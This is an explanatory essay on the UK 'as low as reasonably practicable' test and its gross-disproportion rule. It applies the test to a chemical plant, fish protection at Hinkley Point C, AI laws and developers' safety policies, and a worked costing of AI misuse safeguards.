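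Officials could reasonably prefer different options, and someone would have to settle the disagreement. HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, which considered only risks to people, would have favoured the wall, while an environment agency might well prefer the building.

A company could avoid the valuation in two ways. HSE requires every reasonably practicable combination of measures, so a company with space for both structures might have to build both. An engineer might also find a third design that matches the wall's protection of people and the building's protection of the river.

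### The same calculation in government appraisal

Government economists also use break-even values, usually without a disproportion factor. The UK government calls them switching values. It says that when analysts cannot express one of a proposal's benefits in money, they might calculate how much that benefit would have to be worth for the proposal's total benefits to exceed its total costs. They should then use past evidence to explain whether the benefit is likely to be worth that much.

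The Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of priced benefits to costs is below some threshold. It accepts that a proposal with a ratio below 1 may still be good value if it has significant unpriced benefits. If the benefits cannot be priced at all, officials can compare options by their cost per unit of benefit, such as the cost per kilometre of river protected.

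For the chemical plant, the Treasury's method would in effect use a factor of 1, and the river would have to be worth £563 million rather than £23 million. The two methods also correct for error in opposite directions. The Treasury has found that officials tend to be too optimistic, so it tells them to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates. HSE is more worried that a duty-holder will understate the benefits of a measure it would have to pay for. Each approach makes sense given who produces the figures.

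American agencies call the method break-even analysis. In a 2010 rule on access for disabled people, the US Department of Justice found that the cost of making single-user toilets roomier for wheelchair users exceeded the benefits it could price. It divided the shortfall by the expected number of visits to find how much the unpriced benefits of greater safety, independence and freedom from humiliation would have to be worth. The answer was just under 5 cents a visit where the door opened outwards and about $2.20 where it opened inwards. Most people would probably accept the first figure without a study, but the second is more open to argument.

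Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He thought it especially useful when an agency can put limits on the missing value or compare it with something already valued. Law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner criticized the method in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), arguing that an agency cannot tell whether a benefit reaches the break-even value without some estimate of that benefit, and that the agency should put a number on its estimate even if the evidence is poor.

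Masur and Posner are right about the close cases. An official who says that a river is worth "at least £23 million" should be able to explain why the minimum is not £15 million or £40 million. But justifying the 5-cent toilet door takes only a very low minimum, so asking for a full estimate would add work without changing the decision.

Break-even analysis has kept its official status in the United States through a change of government. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, recommended it. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one.

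People sometimes run the calculation backwards and treat a break-even value as what somebody believes. HS2, the company building a high-speed railway, built a tunnel for £100 million to help shield about 300 Bechstein's bats. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce concluded that HS2 had "implicitly valued" each bat at over £300,000, a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. The arithmetic assumes that every bat would otherwise have died. It also treats the cost of meeting a legal requirement as HS2's own valuation, which it may not be. The requirement itself is disputed. *Why the Nuclear Regulatory Review is flawed* (2026), a briefing from The Wildlife Trusts, a group of conservation charities, reports that Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, did not advise building the tunnel.

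### Fish at Hinkley Point C

The Taskforce's best-known example is fish protection at Hinkley Point C. The power station will draw in 132,000 litres of water a second from the Severn estuary to cool its reactors, along with fish. EDF, the developer, must protect the fish under its planning consent and a marine licence, both granted in 2013.

The gross-disproportion test does not govern this duty. Habitats law requires regulators to be certain that a project will not damage the integrity of a protected site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says the regulators' findings must remove all reasonable scientific doubt. In one case, losing 0.54% of a habitat counted as an adverse effect. A developer cannot meet that standard by showing the protection is expensive. But the public argument has been about whether the protection is worth its cost, and the two sides have used very different figures.

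The Taskforce put the cost of three systems at £700 million: £500 million for intake heads that draw water in slowly from the side, £150 million for a system that returns fish to the sea, and £50 million for an acoustic fish deterrent. It cited EDF's estimate that the systems would save 0.083 salmon, 0.028 sea trout, 6 river lamprey, 18 allis shad and 528 twaite shad a year. More recent estimates suggest that the twaite shad figure may be below 100.

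Those figures add up to about 552 fish a year. Over sixty years, £700 million without discounting is about £21,000 for each fish saved. If the twaite shad figure is only 100 a year, the cost rises to about £94,000 a fish. A disproportion factor of 10 would lower the break-even value to £2,100 or £9,400 a fish, which would still be hard to defend for anything but a very rare species.

Conservation groups dispute both halves of the calculation. MacAulay (2025), writing for the Rivers Trust in *Attacking nature protections with fudged figures is not the solution*, complained that newspapers had given the whole £700 million as the price of the acoustic deterrent, which costs £50 million. Devon and Severn IFCA, the local fisheries regulator, described the £700 million as unverified in its *Update on Hinkley Point C Nuclear Power Station, Somerset* (2026).

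The industry defends the larger figure. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Hinkley Point C and fish protection* quotes The Wildlife Trusts as saying that EDF has passed off plant safety measures as fish protection. It replies that EDF designed the intake heads and the return system specifically to protect fish, and that reactors of the same type in France and Finland have neither. That is a good reason to count some of their cost, but perhaps not all. Under HSE's rules for an ALARP calculation, a duty-holder may claim only costs that relate to the safety measure. Any power station cooled by seawater needs intakes of some kind, so the cost of protecting fish is the extra cost of this design over an ordinary one, which the Taskforce does not give.

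The dispute over the number of fish is even wider. Devon and Severn IFCA says that the station will kill the equivalent of over 4.6 million adult fish a year, including 450 tonnes of cod, whiting and herring. It said in an earlier statement, *D&S IFCA challenges flawed evidence base and recommendations*, that regulators and the Secretary of State had already accepted the evidence behind these figures. The Nuclear Industry Association replies that the Taskforce was concerned only with species that habitats law protects, and that regulators have agreed a figure of 44 tonnes a year for all fish killed without the acoustic deterrent.

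Both sides therefore claim official support for figures that differ tenfold. The two sides may be measuring different things, since Devon and Severn IFCA converts larvae and young fish into an equivalent number of adults, while the Nuclear Industry Association does not explain how it reached its weight. The Wildlife Trusts also give two figures that do not match, 4.6 million fish a year and 182 million over sixty years. At 4.6 million a year, the sixty-year total would be 276 million.

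The useful comparison for deciding on the deterrent is between its own cost and the extra fish it would save once the slow intakes and return system are in place. The Taskforce instead compared the cost of all three systems with the benefit to a few protected species, although the intakes and return system presumably help other fish too. Its critics compared the deterrent's £50 million cost with the station's whole catch, much of which the deterrent might not prevent.

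The cost could be far lower than £21,000 a fish. If the deterrent saved 1% of the 4.6 million adult fish, it would cost about £18 a fish over sixty years, before running costs. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count a whiting and an endangered shad equally, but at £18 a fish that decision might not matter much.

Regulators mainly lack a reliable figure for how many fish the deterrent would save. EDF's *Fish protection measures at Hinkley Point C* reports that 14 tagged twaite shad came within 30 metres of the intakes with the sound off and only one with it on. EDF concludes that the system is over 90% effective, which is encouraging but rests on very few fish. Shad respond to high-frequency sound, while cod, whiting, bass and salmon need lower frequencies. By June 2026, Devon and Severn IFCA had seen no results from trials of the low-frequency version.

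The new deterrent seems to have removed one conflict between harms. EDF had proposed a system with more than 250 underwater loudspeakers. It says the replacement is compact enough to install and maintain without divers, so nobody has to weigh harm to fish against divers' safety.

The Taskforce would prefer to avoid such arguments by letting nuclear developers pay a fixed sum into a nature fund instead of assessing each harm. It suggested that the sum might be £1 million an acre for the most protected areas, and said that the payment should exceed the likely cost of any harm to nature. Checking this requires a rough upper limit on what the harm is worth, so somebody would still have to value it, though only once for the whole industry. A charge per acre would also be a poor guide to the harm at Hinkley Point C, which depends on how much water the station takes in rather than how much land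 it covers. Devon and Severn IFCA argues that generic measures cannot offset such marine losses at all. According to The Wildlife Trusts' *EDF makes distorted claims about Hinkley C fish deterrent*, leading nature groups and over 60 MPs have asked the Energy Secretary to reject three of the Taskforce's recommendations.

Most of the disputed £700 million matters less and less to what happens next, because the intake heads are already on the seabed and a boring machine has finished the 620-metre tunnel that will return fish to the sea (World Nuclear News, *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish*, 2026). EDF decided in 2017 not to install the deterrent, and spent years trying to have the requirement removed before it began developing the new version. Natural England (2026) denies demanding design changes and says it is only advising on protection that everyone agreed to in 2013.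 EDF is due to submit its research on the deterrent for approval later in 2026.

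## How much risk reduction do AI laws and developers' policies require?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely mention the cost of safety. British health and safety law takes cost into account and already covers AI at work. But the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are mostly subject to European rules, American state laws and safety policies they wrote themselves. These rules and policies tend to require "acceptable" remaining risk or "sufficient" safeguards, and leave the developer to decide what those words mean. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to reduce the chance or severity of harm from its system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or cutting it off from the internet.

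### AI under British safety law

HSE published an outline of its approach to AI in January 2026. According to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the regulator does not treat AI as an exceptional kind of risk, because most of the law it enforces sets goals and can accommodate new technology. If a use of AI affects health and safety at work, HSE expects a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The controls should also address cyber security threats.

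Suppose a warehouse firm buys forklift trucks that an AI system steers. If a £20,000 sensor would stop a truck when somebody steps in front of it, the firm must apply the same test as for a truck with a driver. It may find it harder, though, to estimate how often the AI system will make a mistake, and it has less relevant good practice to follow. Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* reports that HSE wants this to change as benchmarks develop, until AI risk is no longer novel and firms manage it like any other risk.

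HSE says its role covers AI that affects safety in the workplaces it regulates, AI in the design and supply of work machinery, and AI relevant to its other duties, such as building safety and chemicals. Releasing a chatbot to the public does not fit easily into that list. Section 3 of the 1974 Act might still apply, since a developer in Britain is an employer whose business could put people it does not employ at risk, but no court appears to have considered this.

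A nuclear operator that wants AI to help run a reactor must show ONR that the risk is ALARP, as it would for any other equipment. ONR has also worked with its American and Canadian counterparts on principles for using AI in nuclear plants.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run the electricity supply. When its rules take effect, providers will have to eliminate or reduce these systems' risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. They will also have to be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

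Article 9 of the EU AI Act seems closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable". Read literally, it would require a provider to spend £10 million to remove a small risk if engineers knew how to do it. However, it covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. A provider might argue that a ruinously expensive measure is not reasonable, and the courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

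An earlier draft of the EU's AI Act required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially if courts interpreted it narrowly. They thought it would produce neither a proportionate burden on companies nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made the value judgements involved more explicit.

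Fraser and Bello y Villarino based their account of reasonableness on negligence law and the European rules for medical devices. Their proposal would therefore take cost into account, and it is closer to Lord Mance's reading of "reasonably practicable" than to HSE's stricter one. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or help judge what is reasonable, and the people affected to have a meaningful say, so that a company would not decide alone how much risk others should bear.

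### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer decides in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of capability. It includes a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code prescribes the procedure in some detail, but the developer chooses and justifies the criteria.

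OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public account of how it follows the code. The framework has three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the second tier when it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and the third when, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning outdated.

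OpenAI says it judges residual risk in light of safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". Although this wording resembles ALARP's, OpenAI is matching the strength of its safeguards to the size of the danger, whereas the gross-disproportion test compares the cost of a safeguard with the danger it removes. A developer could therefore follow OpenAI's rule without considering what a safeguard costs.

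The same document serves as the framework OpenAI needs under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but does not set how far they must reduce those risks. OpenAI's definition of the risks covered includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Unlike HSE's criterion for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people, this definition includes no frequency, so it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

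In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed it only after agreeing amendments modelled on California's law, and these appear to have removed the ban. Under the original wording, a court might have had to decide whether an omitted safeguard was too expensive to be reasonable, whereas under California's approach it would mainly decide whether the developer did what it said it would do.

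### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Because the law leaves so much to developers, their own policies matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in 2023. In later versions it kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under those rules, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below a danger threshold, or if the company had put in place the safeguards required above that threshold. The commitment did not depend on what the safeguards cost or what other developers were doing.

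Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

In the ALARP calculation, this argument concerns the benefit of a pause as well as its cost. HSE's chemical company can be fairly sure that a blast wall will protect its neighbours whatever other chemical companies do, but Anthropic's pause might prevent little harm if a rival released a similar model a month later.

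Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate Anthropic's own research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
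- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is careless and close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

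Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset some people. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. HSE gives duty-holders less room to rely on what their competitors do.

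### Does Anthropic weigh cost?

Anthropic comes closest of the three companies to an open comparison of risks and benefits. Every three to six months, it must publish a report explaining whether it believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why. But the gross-disproportion test requires a comparison for each further safeguard, rather than for the model as a whole.

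Suppose a model will bring benefits worth £1 billion and cause £100 million of expected harm. A £1 million safeguard would reduce the harm by £50 million. The developer could pass a risk-benefit test without the safeguard, because the model's benefits would still outweigh its risks. Under the gross-disproportion test, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard, because it costs only a fiftieth of the harm it prevents.

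Now suppose the expected harm is £2 billion and every remaining safeguard would cost vastly more than the harm it would prevent. The model fails the risk-benefit test. The gross-disproportion test would not stop its release, although HSE might do so by classing the risk as unacceptable.

One of Anthropic's commitments does depend on the cost of an individual safeguard. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. This is a little like following relevant good practice, except that no regulator has approved the safeguard and Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model until it has matched it.

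The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report. The policy requires outside review in some cases, such as when the company has substantially redacted a report about a highly capable model. The outside reviewers comment on the decision but do not make it.

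### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a "Critical" model, the safeguards must also be sufficient during development. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An incident that killed 500 people could fall short of this definition but still count under the separate framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

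A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The group considers four things:

- how capable the model is;
- how it could cause severe harm;
- how well the safeguards work;
- how much risk other developers' models already create.

The cost of the safeguards is not on the list. The group does seem to consider cost when choosing which safeguards to recommend, because it tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". But preferring the cheaper of two adequate options does not excuse OpenAI from having an adequate one.

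Competition can lower the requirement at OpenAI, as it can at Anthropic. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

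These rules use marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, notes that developers choose different baselines and that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk will have more than doubled after eight increases. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if the company also considers the risk that earlier models added.

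In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was still rewriting it after determining that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cyber security. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how, before each stage of a model's development and release, the company reviews whether the combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This sufficiency test still has no stated allowance for cost.

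OpenAI discloses some of the time and computing power that its precautions take. It says its requirements slow the release of models, and in 2026 it held some models back. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. An ALARP assessment would need figures like that, along with an estimate of the harm the monitoring prevents.

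Google DeepMind's standard is less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies, and one of its assessments appears to be of Google DeepMind's, judging by a danger threshold it quotes. The developer promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, words that the assessment calls "vague and discretionary". The developer scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance and had no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. The assessment recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each field, ideally as a probability and a severity. That would give AI something like the upper limit in HSE's tolerability framework, but would not settle how much further a developer should reduce risk below that limit.

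### Proposals to use ALARP for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on other industries to consider risk thresholds, which are limits defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. They observed that AI companies had instead set capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. Risk thresholds address the danger more directly, but a company can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

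*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP itself, but to the narrower problem of whether engineers should use a complex model, such as a neural network, in work where a mistake could injure people or damage the environment. Accepting such models too readily would make catastrophic failures more likely, but refusing all of them would sacrifice useful technology. The engineers would estimate the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, take account of the benefits, and compare the model with the alternatives. For example, a firm might replace a standard formula for checking a bridge with a neural network that finds more cracks but occasionally misses one the formula would have caught.

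The paper defines ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate to benefits gained". It leaves out the word "gross", so a safeguard that costs twice the value of the harm it prevents might fail this version of the test but pass HSE's.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP to the most capable general-purpose models. It is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators already have to write them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI has begun to introduce safety cases too, having described them in September as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

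The paper starts from a problem with ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity may seem infinite, and no probability above zero would be low enough to permit its release. The paper presents ALARP as a way to ease this problem, because a developer could deploy the model despite the remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The developer would still have to give the harm a finite weight, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

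*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists ALARP among the established techniques for deciding how much risk to accept, and contrasts these with the capability thresholds and marginal-risk comparisons that AI developers use.

The table sets out the standards that now exist or will soon apply.

| Standard | Who must show it | What they must show | Can cost excuse inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
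| British health and safety law, for AI at work | Employer | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Yes, if grossly disproportionate |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk is reduced as far as technically feasible and the rest is acceptable | Not expressly, though "reasonably" may leave room |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signs it | Risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Not expressly |
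| California's 2025 Act | Large developer | It has published a framework and follows it | The Act sets no required level of risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Benefits justify the risks; stronger proof in two situations | Partly: the model's benefits count, and competition can remove the duty to delay |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Not expressly, though a rival's weaker safeguards can lower the requirement |
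| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Risk appears to need only an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level | Unclear |

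## How would the test choose among AI safeguards?

Outside British workplace law, none of these rules requires an AI developer to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison. The hypothetical case below shows what one would involve, using illustrative figures for a single year.

A developer is about to release a model that people could misuse in two ways. Without safeguards, fraudsters would use it to steal £8 million. Terrorists could use it to prepare an attack that kills 1,000 people. At £2 million a death, that is a loss of £2 billion, but nobody knows how likely such an attack is. Either kind of misuse could also damage public trust, which has no agreed price. The example applies HSE's test to fraud even though British health and safety law doesn't protect people's savings.

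| Safeguard | What it does | Cost | Fraud averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | A smaller AI system checks requests and answers, and blocks harmful ones | £6 million | £3 million |
| Verified access | Users must prove who they are before they can use sensitive functions | £20 million | £1 million |
| Three-month delay | The developer releases the model a quarter of a year late | £150 million in revenue | £2 million |

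The delay prevents a quarter of the fraud because criminals cannot use the model for a quarter of the year. The £150 million is the revenue the new model would bring in beyond what customers already pay for the old one.

### Is any of this good practice already?

HSE would ask about good practice before looking at any of these sums. Misuse classifiers have the best claim to be good practice. Anthropic uses them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its newest version, notes that OpenAI has a similar two-stage system. In both, a check that uses little compute screens all the traffic, and one that uses more examines whatever the first has flagged.

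That makes classifiers common among leading developers, but a regulator would still have to weigh their costs and risks for the whole industry before recognising them as good practice. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of what a developer should do about fraud.

Verified access is newer and more varied, so a regulator could learn from existing schemes but could not treat them as a standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, initially through a programme with roughly 200 partner organisations. Anthropic also has a verification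 programme for life scientists.

AI developers also have no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use scores like these to set a minimum standard for every classifier.

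If a regulator recognised misuse classifiers as good practice, the developer could no longer object that £6 million is too much to spend to avert £3 million of fraud. No regulator has, so the developer has to consider each safeguard on its merits.

### The classifier

The classifier costs twice as much as the fraud it averts, so the test would require it at a disproportion factor of 2 or higher. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £30 million for it.

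This answer doesn't require estimating the chance of an attack or putting a price on public trust, because preventing either harm would only add to the benefit. The missing figures would matter only if the factor were 1. The classifier would then need another £3 million of benefit, which it would get by reducing the yearly chance of the attack by about 1 in 670.

### Verified access

Verified access costs £20 million and averts £1 million of fraud, so fraud alone cannot justify it at a disproportion factor of 10. Under the break-even rule for partly priced harms, it needs another £20 million ÷ 10 − £1 million = £1 million of expected benefit. The attack would cause a £2 billion loss, so verified access passes the test if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 2,000.

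That break-even probability is a reduction in the yearly chance of an attack, which can be much smaller than the chance itself. If identity checks would stop half of all attacks, the yearly chance without them must be at least 1 in 1,000 for the checks to break even, or at least 1 in 200 if they would stop only a tenth. The developer can ask different people to estimate the chance of an attack and the share the checks would stop, since someone who knows how criminals get round identity checks may know nothing about biological weapons.

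Public trust could change the test's result, but it probably matters less than the probability estimate. If an attack would also destroy trust worth another £2 billion, the break-even probability halves to 1 in 4,000, a modest change when experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of 100. Under HSE's division of responsibility, the developer would have to consider the 1,000 deaths but could usually leave wider public concern to the regulator.

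If the experts think that access would reduce the chance of an attack by somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the calculation cannot settle the matter. HSE's old precautionary rule for major-hazard sites would have applied if there was good reason to believe that many people might be seriously harmed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives such a reason for a real model, reporting that the company's tests showed Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon.

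Under that rule, the developer would have to adopt verified access if it looked reasonable on its face. It probably does, since banks already check their customers' identities. But an inspector might hesitate to require it if the checks were easy to fool, or if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model without verification.

### The delay

If the £150 million is lost for good, the delay needs another £13 million of expected benefit at a factor of 10. To provide that, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of the attack by about 1 in 150. If the delay works only by keeping the model off the market for three months, it removes about a quarter of the year's risk, so the yearly chance of an attack would have to be at least 1 in 38. Few people would release a model they thought was that dangerous, regardless of the result of the calculation.

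If customers would instead buy three months later, HSE's rule on deferred production would let the developer count only the interest on the delayed revenue, which is about £1.3 million at 3.5% a year. The delay would then cost less than the £2 million of fraud it averts, so it would pass even at a factor of 1 and with the attack left out of the calculation.

HSE applies the deferral rule where a plant's life depends on how long it operates, not on the calendar. But an AI model goes out of date as competitors release better ones, and a customer who signs with a rival may not come back. A three-month delay loses three months of sales if the developer's next model still replaces this one on the original date. It only postpones the revenue if the developer's whole series of models moves back by three months and customers wait.

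The real figure is probably in between. At a factor of 10, the delay passes the test counting fraud alone if no more than about an eighth of the revenue is permanently lost. The developer might therefore learn more by finding out whether its customers would wait than by studying the attack again. It should also subtract the costs it avoids by not running the model. If computing would have used up half of the revenue, the developer can lose at most £75 million, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 360.

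An inspector should be careful with the deferral argument, though, because the fraud may also only be deferred. If the model is both released and retired three months later, the crimes people commit with it also start and end three months later. At HSE's 1.5% rate for safety benefits, delaying £2 million of fraud by three months is worth only £7,500. The delay would then fail the test even if revenue were only deferred, unless the developer used the time to make the model safer. A lasting improvement that cut the chance of the attack by just 1 in 16,000 would be enough.

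The table shows how far the chance of the attack has to fall for each safeguard to pass. It is based on the original figures and the assumption that the delay averts £2 million of fraud.

| Safeguard | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | 1 in 670 | No reduction needed | No reduction needed |
| Verified access | 1 in 105 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Delay, revenue lost | 1 in 14 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 150 |
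| Delay, revenue deferred | No reduction needed | No reduction needed | No reduction needed |

Of the three safeguards, only verified access requires the developer to consider the probability of an attack. Any disproportion factor of at least 2 is enough to decide whether to adopt the classifier. The decision about the delay depends more on the accounting than on any weapons expert's advice.

### Each safeguard leaves less for the next one to do

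The figures so far are for each safeguard on its own. Once the developer installs the classifier, £5 million of fraud remains. If verified access still stops an eighth of that, it averts £625,000 instead of £1 million, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,450.

The attack also becomes less likely. Suppose the classifier and verified access would each halve the chance of it. Verified access alone passes the test if the yearly chance of an attack with no safeguards is at least 1 in 1,000. With the classifier already in place, verified access removes only a quarter of that original chance, and the original chance must be at least about 1 in 360 for it to pass. A developer who estimated each safeguard's benefit separately and added the estimates would count some averted attacks twice.

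The result also depends on the order in which the developer adopts the safeguards. If access comes first, the classifier averts only £2.6 million of fraud, and at a disproportion factor of 2 it no longer passes the test when only fraud is counted.

HSE's choice of baseline complicates this further. A developer with no safeguards could treat the classifier and verified access as one package, which would cost £26 million and avert about £3.6 million of fraud, a ratio of about 7. At a factor of 10, the package passes without any estimate of the attack. As with the two options at the chemical plant, the cheap part makes up for the expensive part. A developer that already has a classifier would assess verified access on its own, and would have to count the harm from the attack to justify adding it.

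A developer that wanted to do less could also use packages to justify it. If it assessed the classifier and the delay together, the pair would cost £156 million and avert £4.25 million of fraud, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 37. HSE's rule against costing an extravagant version of a measure ought to prevent this, because a developer can run the classifier without delaying the release. It is safest to assess both the package and each of its parts.

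One safeguard can also reduce the cost of another. A classifier costs the developer more when it blocks paying customers with legitimate work. If verified biologists can use a separate version, the developer can keep strict limits on everyone else and lose less business. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it wants verified researchers to have access to biological capabilities that the public still can't use in Fable 5.

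### What misuse classifiers cost

Developers have published figures for some of the burdens safeguards impose, mostly added computing and refused requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the newer version at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of real traffic ending on 1 January 2026 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries.

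The new system uses far less computation, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older system, which makes the drop about 30%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be a little lower.

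Suppose the developer in the example spends £600 million a year on computing to run its model. The classifier would cost £6 million if it added 1% to that bill, but £142 million if it added 23.7%. The higher cost is 47 times the fraud averted, so at a factor of 10 the developer could refuse the classifier unless it also cut the chance of the attack by about 1 in 180. If a fraud classifier's costs fell as fast as those of Anthropic's weapons classifier, a safeguard that was arguably optional in early 2025 would have become compulsory a year later.

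The cost of safeguards includes staff as well as computing. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards.

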